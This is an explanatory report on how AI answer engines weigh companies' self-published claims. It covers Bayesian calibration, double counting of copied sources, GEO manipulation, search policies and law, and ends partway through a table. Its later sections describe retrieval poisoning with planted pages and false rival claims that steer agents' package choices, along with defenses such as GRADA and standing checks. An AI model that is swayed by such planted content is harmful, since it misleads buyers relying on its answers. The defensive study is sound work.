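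The two sides largely agree that the policy changed. Anthropic says it always intended the policy to be a "living document," but many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic may be right that the old rules had become unworkable. But people who had relied on the pledge had reason to expect it to hold under competitive pressure, which was part of the executive's reason for dropping it.

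The statement's claim that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is harder to defend, at least for this change, because the company announced the new policy and explained its reasons at length. But the announcement never uses the word "pause," so an answer engine that read only that page could summarize the new policy fairly accurately without telling the user which promise Anthropic had dropped.

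Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended the company mainly by pointing to its actions. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies controlled by China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, acknowledges "many mistakes" but argues that a leading company with responsible practices can push its competitors to adopt them. The essay rejects a general halt to AI development as neither feasible nor desirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

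The same essay announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait.

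A company gives something up when it makes a delay like this, so the delay is better evidence of its priorities than a slogan. But most of what the public knows about this delay comes from Anthropic, and a voluntary delay is different from a rule requiring one. Anthropic says it has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. If they are free to publish what they find, their reports could eventually provide independent evidence about the company's practices.

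No audit could settle whether Anthropic is "a safe AI company", because the two sides don't share a standard for safety. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed the statement even though the institute's index had given Anthropic its joint highest grade. His signature is consistent with that grade, because the best of the eight companies may still fall well short of what he considers safe.

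The answer to whether Anthropic has committed to pausing depends on the date. A model trained on text from 2025 could have correctly learned that the company had made such a pledge, but it would have been out of date a few months later. Anthropic then revised the policy three more times between April 2 and May 26, 2026, so a model answering from its weights would have trouble staying current even if every version accurately described what the company did.

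## What self-published claims do to calibration about industry practice

Suppose that 1,000 vendors sell the kind of software the hospital needs, and that 600 of them encrypt their backups. On their websites, 90% of those 600 claim to do so, and so do 50% of the other 400. These numbers are made up, but they are enough to work out what a claim is worth:

| | Claims to encrypt backups | Makes no claim | Total |
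|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypts them | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Doesn't | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

Before looking at a vendor's website, a model should give a 60% probability that the vendor encrypts its backups. If the vendor claims to encrypt them, the probability should rise to 540/740, or 73%.

### The cost of repeating a claim as certain

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures the quality of stated probabilities. Each vendor's outcome is 1 if it encrypts its backups and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and these outcomes, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

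Suppose the true share is b and the model always answers q. Its expected score is then

b(1 − b) + (q − b)²

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, use this formula to score models against exact answers. The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the best possible probability, and the second is the penalty for choosing a different one. For the 740 vendors that make the claim, b is 0.73:

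| Model's answer | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 73% | 0.20 |
| 60%, ignoring the claim | 0.21 |
| 100%, repeating the claim as certain | 0.27 |

Repeating the claim as certain is worse than ignoring it. It costs about 0.06, while using the claim correctly gains only about 0.02.

Models sometimes state probabilities this extreme. *Depth or Description?* (2026) reports that four models answered exactly 0 or 100 between 89% and 99% of the time when asked for percentages about animals' traits. But most people would also be nearly certain whether a given animal has feathers, so the same models might give less extreme answers about backups.

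### Mistaking claims for practice

The purchasing manager might instead ask how common encrypted backups are. Because 740 of the 1,000 vendors claim to have them, a model that had learned the answer from vendors' websites could easily give a figure of 74%, which is 14 percentage points too high.

Claims are also slow to reflect changes in practice. If p is the share of vendors that encrypt, the share that claim to is

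c = 0.9p + 0.5(1 − p)

Suppose 90% of vendors that encrypt their backups say so on their websites, and 50% of vendors that don't encrypt them claim to anyway. If the share of vendors that encrypt fell from 60% to 20%, the share claiming to would fall only from 74% to 58%. Even if no vendor encrypted its backups, half would still claim to. Someone who knew the 90% and 50% rates could calculate how many vendors encrypt from how many claim to, but reading more websites won't reveal those rates, because true and false claims look the same there.

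A more careful model could still go wrong by considering only the vendors that publish. Suppose it has learned that 73% of the vendors making the claim really encrypt their backups. If it has no information about the other 260 vendors, it may report 73% for the whole industry, which is 13 points too high even though it discounted each claim correctly. It might also give 73% for a vendor that made no claim, when the right answer is 60/260, or 23%.

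This mistake is hard to avoid because when a vendor has said nothing, there is no page for a search engine to retrieve or for training data to include.

### When silence is evidence

In the example, silence is stronger evidence than a claim. A claim multiplies the odds that a vendor encrypts its backups by 1.8 (0.9/0.5), while silence divides them by 5 (0.5/0.1).

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that buyers can learn from a seller's silence when sellers can prove their claims at no cost. Suppose five vendors encrypt 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of their backups, and each can publish proof. If none did, buyers would assume the average, 60%, so the vendors at 100% and 80% would gain by publishing. The average for the other three would then be 40%, so the vendor at 60% would publish, followed by the one at 40%. Only the vendor at 20% would stay silent, and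 buyers would infer from its silence that it was the worst.

This argument holds only if vendors can easily prove their claims, and buyers know that the vendor has the information and notice when it's missing. An audit report comes closest to proof, but many vendors share theirs only on request. A small vendor may also say nothing because nobody there has had time to write a security page.

An answer engine may also miss a claim that exists. If its search overlooks 30% of claims, it will find none for 37% of the vendors that encrypt and 65% of those that don't. Finding nothing should then lower the probability that a vendor encrypts to only 46%, compared with 23% if the vendor is known to have made no claim. "I found no statement about backups" is therefore useful information only if the engine has searched the vendor's site properly.

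### When a claim carries no information

A sentence on a website is usually much weaker than proof. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed this kind of communication, known as cheap talk, in 1982. In their model, a sender who knows the truth sends a free, uncheckable message to a receiver, who then chooses an action. The two want somewhat different actions. Crawford and Sobel proved that the message can at best reveal which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that fewer ranges are possible as the two sides' interests diverge. In their best-known example, the truth is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the sender wants an action at least 0.25 above the receiver's ideal, the message conveys no information.

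A vendor that wants the sale regardless of how it handles backups is an extreme case. The value of its claim therefore depends on whatever keeps vendors without encryption from making the same claim, such as honest employees, fear of a lawsuit or the prospect of an audit. The table keeps everything else in the example fixed and changes only how many of the 400 vendors without encryption claim to have it:

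| Share of non-encrypting vendors that make the claim | Probability after a claim | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 14% |
| 30% | 82% | 18% |
| 50% | 73% | 23% |
| 70% | 66% | 33% |
| 90% | 60% | 60% |

GEO could change these probabilities in either direction. If it leads more vendors without encryption to publish the claim, both claims and silence become less informative. But if it mainly leads the 60 silent vendors that do encrypt to say so, the probability that a vendor encrypts would rise to 75% for those that make the claim and fall to zero for those that don't.

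### When an interested party's word is enough

Philosophers disagree about whether a listener needs a special reason to believe what someone says. Elizabeth Fricker, in the tradition of David Hume, argues that listeners should have grounds for thinking a speaker trustworthy. Tyler Burge, in an argument closer to Thomas Reid's, holds that people may accept what they are told unless they have stronger reasons not to.

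The dispute matters less for vendors' claims than it might seem. Hume counted a witness's interest in what they say as a reason for suspicion, and for Burge a strong enough interest can cancel the default right to believe them. On either view, the purchasing manager needs some reason to think the vendor wouldn't have made the claim if it were false.

Sometimes there is reason to believe a company's claim about itself, as when outsiders can test it. A vendor that admits its older backups are unencrypted is also fairly believable, since a vendor that encrypted everything would have no reason to say this. For the same reason, a page that lists exceptions deserves more trust than one that gives a blanket assurance.

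Whether 73% is enough to justify belief depends on what the manager will do with the answer. It may be enough to shortlist the vendor, but not to trust it with patient records. If the manager wants to be 90% sure, the claim is sufficient by itself only if at most 15% of vendors without encryption make it.

### Ten copies of one press release

Suppose a vendor issues a press release about its encrypted backups and ten finance sites print it. The copies contain one piece of evidence, so the probability should stay at 73%. A model that treated them as ten independent witnesses would multiply the odds by 1.8 ten times:

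1.5 × 1.8¹⁰ ≈ 536

These odds correspond to a probability of 99.8%. The model's expected Brier score would be 0.27, nearly as bad as if it had assigned the claim a probability of 100%.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in 2001 that if a follower would repeat an expert's opinion whether it was true or false, the follower's agreement adds no evidence for it. But followers who check some of what they repeat do add some evidence. A trade journalist who rewrites a press release after talking to one of the vendor's engineers provides more evidence than a copy of the release would, but less than an independent witness.

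Shao and colleagues calculated how much such partly dependent reports are worth. In their experiment, each report was right 65% of the time, and the researchers varied the correlation between reports from the same source. If a model starts at 50%, three agreeing reports from one source should have these effects:

| Correlation between the reports | Worth in independent reports | Resulting probability |
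|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 1 | 65% |

Even a fairly weak correlation removes most of the value of the extra reports.

When the prompt explained how the reports depended on one another, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three copies of a report almost as if they were three independent reports. Telling Haiku to count each source once helped with copies, but the same instruction made all three models less accurate when reports from one source had independent errors, because it led them to discard good evidence.

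Other tests also suggest that some models can avoid double counting. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models conflicting reports. Repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 2 percentage points, while giving a second report a separate origin changed them by 59. By contrast, duplicates strongly swayed the small, older models that Schuster and colleagues tested.

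A model can recognize that two reports share an origin and still give the second too much weight. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested GPT-5.5 on three sets of medical reports. When asked directly, it identified the independent study in all ten runs for each set, but when it had to weigh the evidence, it gave too much credit to a second report of the same trial in all five runs. In later sets, telling it to group reports by study reduced this error from four runs in five to none.

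These experiments gave the models enough information to work out where reports came from, but web pages often don't. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no rule based only on the content of reports can be right both when they are copies and when they are independent. In the example, two pages with the same claim should give 73% confidence in it if one copied the other and 83% if they are independent, so any single answer will be at least 5 points off in one case.

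Removing duplicate pages can't fully solve this, because whether two pages are independent depends on the question. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) points out that two articles can share a source for one claim and have separate evidence for another. For example, two news stories might both take the encryption claim from a press release but rely on different witnesses for their reports of a breach.

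Asking several models doesn't solve the problem either. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) examines how models identify loan conditions in companies' annual reports. The models agreed on about 89% of filings under either of two rules about which documents to count. But when the rule changed, four systems all changed their answers on the same 310 filings, so a reviewer who checked only disagreements would have seen none of them. The filings also couldn't show how often companies were actually subject to such conditions.

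### How well models estimate rates

A model needs a reasonable starting estimate, such as the 60% in the example, to apply this arithmetic. Models have estimated such rates poorly, although the evidence comes mostly from older models and concerns people more than companies.

*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with ten US datasets on subjects such as income, diabetes and arrests. A score of 100 meant the answers were statistically indistinguishable from the real distribution, and 0 meant they were no better than a crude guess. The highest average score was 41 when questions divided the population by one characteristic and 33 when they used several. On a selection of the harder questions, always answering with the overall rate would have scored 46, more than any model tested.

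Web search didn't fix this in a small test. The researchers chose 11 tasks on which GPT-4.1 had scored 0 and turned on search, but the model scored 0 on all of them again. Some official sources publish detailed tables online, but the web may have had no ready-made answers to these questions.

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked models to estimate 178 statistics, 61 of them about companies' finances, and to say how uncertain they were. For the company statistics, o4-mini's estimate was closer to the truth than an estimate from five randomly chosen companies only 51% of the time. The models were also overconfident. For the best ones, a range had to extend about three standard deviations either side of the estimate to cover 80% of the true values, while 1.3 would be enough for a calibrated bell curve.

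The estimates were still useful. Combining o4-mini's estimate with data from five companies beat using the data alone about 70% of the time. If the same held for security, a buyer who could inspect a few vendors would do best to combine the findings with the model's estimate.

Even a model that starts with the right rate may give it too little weight. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) measures how much weight models give their initial views when an outside source suggests an answer. In arithmetic tests, nine models had weights between 0.20 and 0.65, where a weight of 1 corresponds to Bayes' rule.

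This matters most for rare practices. Suppose only 20% of vendors test their backups by restoring them, and a claim again multiplies the odds by 1.8. The probability that a vendor making the claim does so should rise to 31%. With a weight of 0.4 on the starting odds, the model's estimate would rise to 51%, making the practice more likely than not. But arithmetic problems have definite answers, so the weights could be quite different for questions about companies.

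### Confidence and abstention on company facts

Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, asked four models 783 factual questions with search turned off and on, and had them state their confidence. Search made the models more accurate but worse calibrated. The table gives the calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence:

| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Calibration error without search | Calibration error with search |
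|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52% | 85% | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 75% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 87% | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Overconfidence, which Kale blames for the larger calibration errors, can't fully explain them. GPT-5 with search was wrong 9% of the time, so its calibration error would have been only 0.09 if it had been 100% confident in every answer. The reported error is nearly twice that, and the other three models' calibration errors also exceed their error rates. Either the models were underconfident about many correct answers or something is wrong with the figures. The figures are therefore weak evidence that search makes models overconfident, although the gains in accuracy are clear.

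Models can also decline to answer. *Attribute or Abstain* (Gibba, Mandara and Mohamed, 2026) asked three systems about companies in six African countries, including 24 companies that didn't exist. Two simple systems, which gave a language model a few retrieved pages and told it to cite a source for every fact, never provided a fact about an invented company. The third, a more complicated agent, reported other, real companies instead for five of the 24.

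The AI judge in this study found that the cited pages supported 98% of the simple systems' claims, but the researchers tried and failed to confirm its judgments with human annotators. Abstention worked because the web contained nothing about the invented companies. It would protect the purchasing manager much less, since a vendor's false claim about its backups has a page supporting it.

No published study appears to have compared models' estimates of how common security or safety practices are with rates from independent audits. The studies above make miscalibration plausible, but they can't show how large it is for these practices, or whether models' estimates are too high or too low.

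### The case for company pages

Self-published claims can improve a model's beliefs even when some of them are false. In the example, a model that ignores the claims and assigns every vendor a probability of 60% has an expected Brier score of 0.24. Assigning 73% to vendors with a claim and 23% to those without one improves the score to 0.19.

Even a naive reading can help a model whose starting estimate is too low. Suppose old training data led a model to estimate that only 40% of vendors encrypt their backups, and it gives the same estimate for vendors that claim to. Repeating the claim as certain would improve its expected score for those vendors from 0.31 to 0.27. In this market, doing so would improve the score of any model that would otherwise give a probability below 46%.

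Kale also found that search corrected 246 of GPT-5-mini's wrong answers and made 26 of its right answers wrong. In a separate test of 288 questions whose answers had recently changed, the models were right 61% to 71% of the time with search available, but always wrong when they didn't use it. These questions weren't about vendors' claims about themselves, but a company's page is often the quickest source for a new product feature or a changed policy.

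News could bias models in the opposite direction from marketing, because journalists report breaches but don't report that a vendor went another year without one. Suppose 600 of 1,000 vendors encrypt their backups, and breaches make the news at 2% of those vendors and 4% of the others. The stories would cover 12 vendors that encrypt and 16 that don't, so a model that learned about the industry only from these stories might conclude that 43% of vendors encrypt, when 60% do.

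A model that read both news and marketing might come close to 60% on average but still be wrong about particular vendors. Small vendors may be described only on their own pages, so the model could underrate large vendors and overrate small ones. This is only an argument, and testing it would take data on real vendors.

### A test that would separate these effects

Researchers would draw a random sample of vendors from a business register, so that vendors without a security page had the same chance of selection as the rest. Auditors would check whether each vendor encrypts its backups. The researchers would separately record whether the vendor claims to, and what the press has reported about it.

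They would then ask models, with search off and again with search on, for the probability that each vendor encrypts its backups and for the share of all vendors that do. To find the causes of any errors, the researchers would also control the context and change one thing at a time:

| Change to the context | Sign of an error |
|---|---|
| Add the vendor's claim | The probability rises above the audited share among vendors that make it |
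| Show the same claim on ten sites instead of one | The probability rises further |
| Add a note that a thorough search found no claim | The probability falls less than the audits justify |
| Add a news story about a breach at another vendor | The probability falls more than the audits justify |

A test with about 100 audited vendors that make the claim should usually be enough to detect the difference between Brier scores of 0.27 and 0.20. In a market like the one in the example, that means auditing about 135 vendors in total. Detecting the smaller effects would require more.

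Testing the effect of training takes a separate experiment, because outsiders can't change what OpenAI or Anthropic trains on. Researchers could train two copies of an open model on the same text, but replace vendors' security pages with unrelated pages in one copy's training data. If the copy trained on the security pages gave higher probabilities with search turned off, those pages would be the likely cause.

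The hardest part would be getting vendors to agree to an audit, since those with unencrypted backups have the most reason to refuse. If all 600 vendors with encryption took part but only half of the other 400 did, the auditors would find that 75% of participants encrypt their backups, when the true rate among all vendors is 60%. The test would then repeat the selection error it was meant to measure. A regulator with the power to inspect any vendor could avoid this. Without one, researchers could start with practices they can check from outside, such as which TLS versions a vendor's server accepts.

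## Rules and technical defenses against misleading claims

A vendor can rewrite its security page so that ChatGPT finds it more easily and quotes it accurately. A dishonest vendor can use the same techniques on a false page, so a rule that bans particular techniques will miss some false pages and apply to some true ones.

Martinez proposes four tests for telling helpful optimization from manipulation, and content has to pass all of them:

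1. The facts and their qualifications are still true after the rewrite.
2. Readers can verify any statistics, reviews and references.
3. The page informs the user and contains no hidden commands to the model.
4. The page discloses its commercial interest and doesn't make up faults in competitors.

Three kinds of page show how far the tests go:

| Test | Truthful trust center | Vendor's list that ranks itself first | "We encrypt all backups" |
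|---|---|---|---|
| Facts still true | Pass | Hard to say, since "best" is vague | Only the vendor knows |
| Real evidence | Pass, if buyers can open the documents | Fail, if the scores have no published method | No evidence to check |
| No hidden commands | Pass | Usually a pass | Pass |
| Interest disclosed | Pass | Doubtful, if the list describes its publisher in the third person | Pass, since it's on the vendor's own site |

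Orbiq's instruction that agents use only the trust center's evidence is plainly visible, so it passes the third test even though it could keep a buyer from learning bad news.

Only the first test could catch a false version of the encryption claim, because the claim has no statistics that could be fake, no commands and no disguise. Nobody outside the vendor can apply that test. The tests work best on content that fakes something visible, such as a review or a reference.

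### Google's spam policy

On May 15, 2026, Google changed the definition of spam in its search policies. Schwartz reports in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* that the old definition covered techniques for deceiving users or manipulating Google into ranking content highly, and that the new one adds attempts "to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search." Sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results.

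PPC Land (2026) points out that Google added no new rules and only made clear that the existing ones apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode. Several of them cover common GEO practices, but with exceptions:

| Rule | What it forbids | What it seems to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled content abuse | Many pages made mainly to manipulate rankings, by AI or otherwise | One well-written page, true or false |
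| Cloaking | Showing search engines different content in order to manipulate rankings and mislead users | The same content in a format that is easier to crawl |
| Link spam | Paid articles with links that pass on ranking credit | Paid articles whose links have a "sponsored" tag |
| Site reputation policy | Outside content placed on a respected site mainly to exploit its ranking | Press release services, and advertorials meant for the site's own readers |

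These rules date from a time when links were the main goal. A GEO agency may only need an article to mention its client's name, and a mention without a link isn't link spam. PPC Land says the policy also addresses "inauthentic mentions," but the wording it quotes is advice that seeking them "isn't as helpful as it might seem," not a ban.

It is also not always clear what counts as cloaking. PPC Land reports that Google and Bing warned in February 2026 against making separate pages for AI crawlers. Google's policy defines cloaking more narrowly, requiring an intent to manipulate rankings and mislead users. A plain-text copy of an article probably doesn't meet that definition, but a bot version of a sponsored article that leaves out the word "sponsored" comes much closer.

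There is little evidence yet of how strictly Google enforces the policy in AI answers. Its clearest action against self-promotion came in January, four months before the change, when it demoted sites that published lists ranking themselves first. This didn't eliminate such lists. PPC Land expects enforcement to lag, as it has before. Google announced its site reputation rule in March 2024, began enforcing it by hand that May, and was still developing automatic detection in 2025. Google doesn't apply manual penalties under that rule in the European Economic Area. The European Commission has been investigating the rule since November 2025 under EU competition law for digital platforms.

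None of the practices in the table depends on whether a statement is true. A vendor follows the rules if it publishes one clear security page, shows the same page to people and crawlers, and buys no links, even if the page falsely claims that the vendor's backups are encrypted.

### DeepSeek's filter and other engines

On October 17, 2026, DeepSeek opened its search engine to outside developers and said the engine filters out SEO spam, GEO manipulation and low-quality AI content. Developers can see two scores for every result. One rates the source's authority, with 4 as the highest tier. The other combines relevance, authority, freshness and other signals, and determines the order of the results.

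Mohanadasan (2026), in *I tested DeepSeek's new search API*, made 110 calls to the API. In a sample of 1,000 results for queries about search marketing, 92% came from the two middle authority tiers. Sources with more authority had higher overall scores, with a median of 0.95 out of 3 in the lowest tier that appeared and 1.98 in the highest.

DeepSeek's documentation and Southern (2026), in *DeepSeek Opens Its In-House Search Engine To Developers*, both describe the authority tier as a rating of the page. But Mohanadasan checked 12 hosts and found that every page on the same host had the same tier. Mohanadasan's own small site got a 1, while spam documents planted on government and university sites got a 4.

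One consultant ran this small test on the day the service opened, but if the pattern holds, DeepSeek's authority score would do little to separate honest vendors from dishonest ones. A small vendor's true and false claims would get the same low tier, and either could get a higher tier by appearing in a sponsored article on a well-known site.

Other engines have published less about how they treat such content, and OpenAI doesn't list its ranking factors. KrASIA's *How much does it cost to get your product mentioned* reports that the Chinese assistant Kimi marks authoritative media with a verified badge and works with the business publication Caixin on financial information. However, the article also reports that AI-written advertorials remain hard to filter.

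The commentator 寻空 (2026), in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信* (roughly, "GEO is running out of time"), notes that an announced filter may not recognize all manipulation. The article also argues that part of the GEO business depends on what AI can't yet judge, so better models would shrink it. This is plausible for fake reviews and invented experts, but less so for claims about backups, which even a smarter model can't inspect.

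### What the law covers

In China, the trade in influence over models' answers continued after the broadcast that exposed the invented smart bracelet. Beijing Youth Daily found in June that the publicity had made more people aware of this trade. Some agencies that used to sell such influence now offer "source management" or more "accurate" descriptions of a brand.

The official response is harder to assess. 星沙时报's *2026下半年GEO优化避坑指南* (2026), a guide to choosing a GEO agency, says that China's internet regulator was still stepping up its "Qinglang" (roughly "clear and bright") campaign on AI in August. The regulator had already run a Qinglang campaign against the misuse of AI in 2025, so the campaign wasn't simply a reaction to the broadcast. The guide is weak evidence of what officials have done, because it uses the campaign to recommend agencies with the right credentials.

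China's existing advertising and unfair competition laws apply to misleading GEO content because they ban false commercial claims. The unfair competition law also bans helping another business mislead customers, for example by organizing fake reviews, and some GEO agencies do much the same thing.

US law has no special rule for claims written for AI systems, and in most cases one probably isn't needed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. If a software vendor falsely claims to encrypt its backups, that claim can mislead buyers whether they see it on a billboard or in a ChatGPT answer. The FTC also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, so the vendor should have evidence about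 its backups even if buyers never see that evidence.

An FTC rule that took effect in October 2024 forbids a company from misrepresenting a website it controls as a source of independent opinions about products that include its own. A ranking on Shopify's own site, under its own name, doesn't obviously violate this rule. A ranking on a separate site that a company secretly owned would be a much clearer violation.

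EU protections depend on who is buying. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive protects consumers and bans paid editorial content that doesn't disclose the payment. A hospital's purchasing manager isn't a consumer, but an older directive on misleading advertising also protects businesses. It covers advertising that is likely to deceive the people "to whom it is addressed or whom it reaches," which fits a claim written for a crawler that reaches the manager through an AI's answer. Courts can require the advertiser to produce evidence for its factual claims.

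EU law also requires companies that provide search results to consumers to disclose payments for a higher ranking. That rule fits GEO less well because the vendor usually pays an agency or a publisher, not the search company.

Courts have barely addressed how to treat a page that only machines read. They could also find it hard to decide who made a false claim. If a vendor wrote "we encrypt most backups" and a model dropped "most," the vendor's own statement would still be true.

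Even so, investigators can use the law against a false statement on a company's own site because they can demand internal documents, as they could in the cases against Zoom and GoDaddy. But they usually act years later, and mostly against companies that have already attracted attention.

### Looking for pages that don't fit

An answer engine has to assess a claim within seconds and can't compel a company to hand over evidence. The easiest option is to look for suspicious text. Martinez reports that Nimase and colleagues tried two filters, one based on the words on a page and one based on how unlikely the text is according to a language model. At least one of them detected deliberate attacks in most set-ups, but in some subject areas both missed certain ordinary, fluent rewrites. Neither filter would flag a plain sentence about encrypted backups.

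A more sophisticated method compares the retrieved pages with each other. Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, start from the observation that a planted page often resembles the user's question closely but has less in common with the honest pages about the same subject. Their system first retrieves ten pages instead of the usual five. It then gives each pair of pages i and j a weight,

w(i, j) = max(0, sim(i, j) − α · [sim(i, q) + sim(j, q)])

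where sim measures how similar two texts are, q is the question and α sets the size of the penalty for resembling it. Each page repeatedly passes some of its score to the pages it has links with, in proportion to these weights, much as Google's original PageRank formula did with web links. The model gets the five pages with the highest final scores.

Some made-up similarities show how the formula works when α is 0.3:

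| Pair of pages | Similarity to each other | Similarity to the question | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest pages | 0.6 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.30 |
| A planted page and an honest page | 0.4 | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0 |
| Two copies of a press release | 1.0 | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.58 |

The planted page isn't connected to the honest page, so it gets no support from it and tends to drop out. But the copies of the press release support each other more strongly than the honest pages do.

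Zheng and colleagues tested the method with one planted page per question. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the false answer on two standard sets of questions:

| Version | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 55.7% | 46.5% |
| Compares the pages' meanings | 26.1% | 29.0% |
| Compares their words | 13.5% | 16.5% |
| Compares their words, with the penalty | 3% | 8.5% |

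Two ordinary reranking models barely helped, because they rank pages by relevance to the question and the planted pages were highly relevant. The method worked less well on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. There, the two versions without the penalty reduced the attack's success by only about 10 points, while the full version reduced it by more than 30.

These are large improvements, but the models are old and the method requires honest pages to outnumber planted ones. The original attack always succeeded when planted pages filled all five places. Zheng and colleagues suggest merging near-identical pages first. This would also deal with copies of a press release, but not with ten pages that make the same claim in different words.

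GRADA would probably miss the vendor's false claim. An ordinary security page reads like other security pages, and pages with similar wording don't necessarily agree on the facts. The former customer's forum post about an unencrypted backup is more likely to be the outlier, so GRADA could remove the only evidence against the vendor.

### Restricting the sources

An answer engine could also use only sources that people have approved. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. A Gemini model answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 articles that experts had written for the service and once by searching the web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs then reviewed most of the answers.

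| | Web search | Approved articles |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed the question | 91.5% | 48.5% |
| Had relevant sources, if it addressed the question | 65% | 78% |
| Publishable with minor edits, if it addressed the question | 72% | 87% |

The reviewers flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35% of the web answers they read. They could flag the approved articles only for being out of date, so the study doesn't show how much more trustworthy those articles were than the web sources. The articles dated from 2011 to 2013, which explains many of the gaps in their coverage. When they didn't cover a question, the model usually reported this instead of guessing.

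Telling a model which sources to prefer did much less. When the prompt included a list of trusted domains, 21% of the model's citations went to those domains, compared with 12% without the list. Technical details seemed to matter more. The service's web version never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster. A separate test, run a few days apart, used the same model and questions but a different output format. In that test, the model cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it.

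An effective list would therefore have to control what the engine can retrieve. Including vendors' own sites would let the false claim through, but excluding them would also block true claims, current prices and product documentation.

An engine limited to a list of sources without vendors' sites would usually have no answer to the purchasing manager's question about backups. Einarsson and colleagues score such a refusal as a failure but consider it close to what a public service should do. It would be reasonable here too, because "I have no independent source for this" is more useful than a false yes. But an engine that refused half of all questions would soon lose its users.

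### Who may say what about whom

In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) avoid the question of whether claims are true. They studied AI agents that choose between software packages based on the publishers' descriptions. In each of 72 test cases, one description contained a false sentence about a rival, such as a claim that it was no longer being developed. On Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the false sentence always made the agent choose the wrong package.

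The proposed defense checks whether a publisher has standing to make a claim:

1. The registry supplies the publisher's identity.
2. A language model works out which product each claim is about.
3. The system accepts a claim if the publisher is talking about its own product, or if the registry has named it as an authority on that kind of claim.
4. The system removes any other claim about a competing product, and the agent chooses again.

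The researchers compared removing the sentence with simply telling the agent where it came from:

| What the researchers did | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary choices that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Presented the description as the publisher's own words | 72 of 72 | 6.2% |
| Also warned that publishers' statements were unverified | 51 of 72 | 9.3% |
| Marked the sentence itself as unverified and not to be relied on | 3 of 72 | 2.8% |
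| Removed the sentence | 0 of 72 | 2.6% |

The agent often attributed the claim to its publisher and then reasoned as if it were true. Writing "the vendor says" evidently doesn't make a model discount the claim, though it may help a human reader.

Across 13 other models, the false sentence succeeded in 50.7% of cases, ranging from 0% with GPT-5.5 to 87.5% with Mistral Nemo. When the sentence was removed, the models still chose the wrong package in 10.3% of those successful cases, although some of them would have chosen it anyway. The check flagged only 6 of 645 ordinary pairs of products with honest descriptions.

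By design, the check would accept "we encrypt all backups" from any vendor, whether or not it is true, because a registry can show who owns a product but not whether the owner's claims are accurate. The check could block a vendor's claim that its rivals leave their backups unencrypted, and it would probably flag much of a typical "best" list.

The check could also make matters worse by removing useful warnings. If a security researcher reports that the vendor's backups are unencrypted, the check would remove the report because it concerns someone else's product, unless the platform had recognized the researcher as an authority. Louck and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend recognizing established security teams, but a former customer with a forum account would probably not qualify. The open web also lacks a registry that reliably records who wrote what, particularly for sponsored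 articles.

Systems that check whether claims are true need a source to compare them with. Louck and colleagues mention RAGShield, which compares claims about government figures with independent publications, but there is usually no such publication about a vendor's backups.

### Signed claims

Another approach is to make companies attach evidence to their claims. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose this for AI models and the software around them. A developer would sign statements about things like the data and code it used and the results of a security scan. The signature would also cover a digital fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Before using the model, a buyer's system would check the signatures and evidence, then accept the model, block it or hold it for review. If evidence were missing, the system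 would apply stricter checks and could hold the model.

The paper is a proposal with a plan for testing and has no results yet. Tan and colleagues say the scheme depends on wide adoption and can't rule out hidden behavior in a model.

The same idea could apply to the vendor's backups, but its value would depend on who signed:

| Who signs | What a valid signature would show |
|---|---|
| The vendor | The vendor made this statement, and nobody has changed it since |
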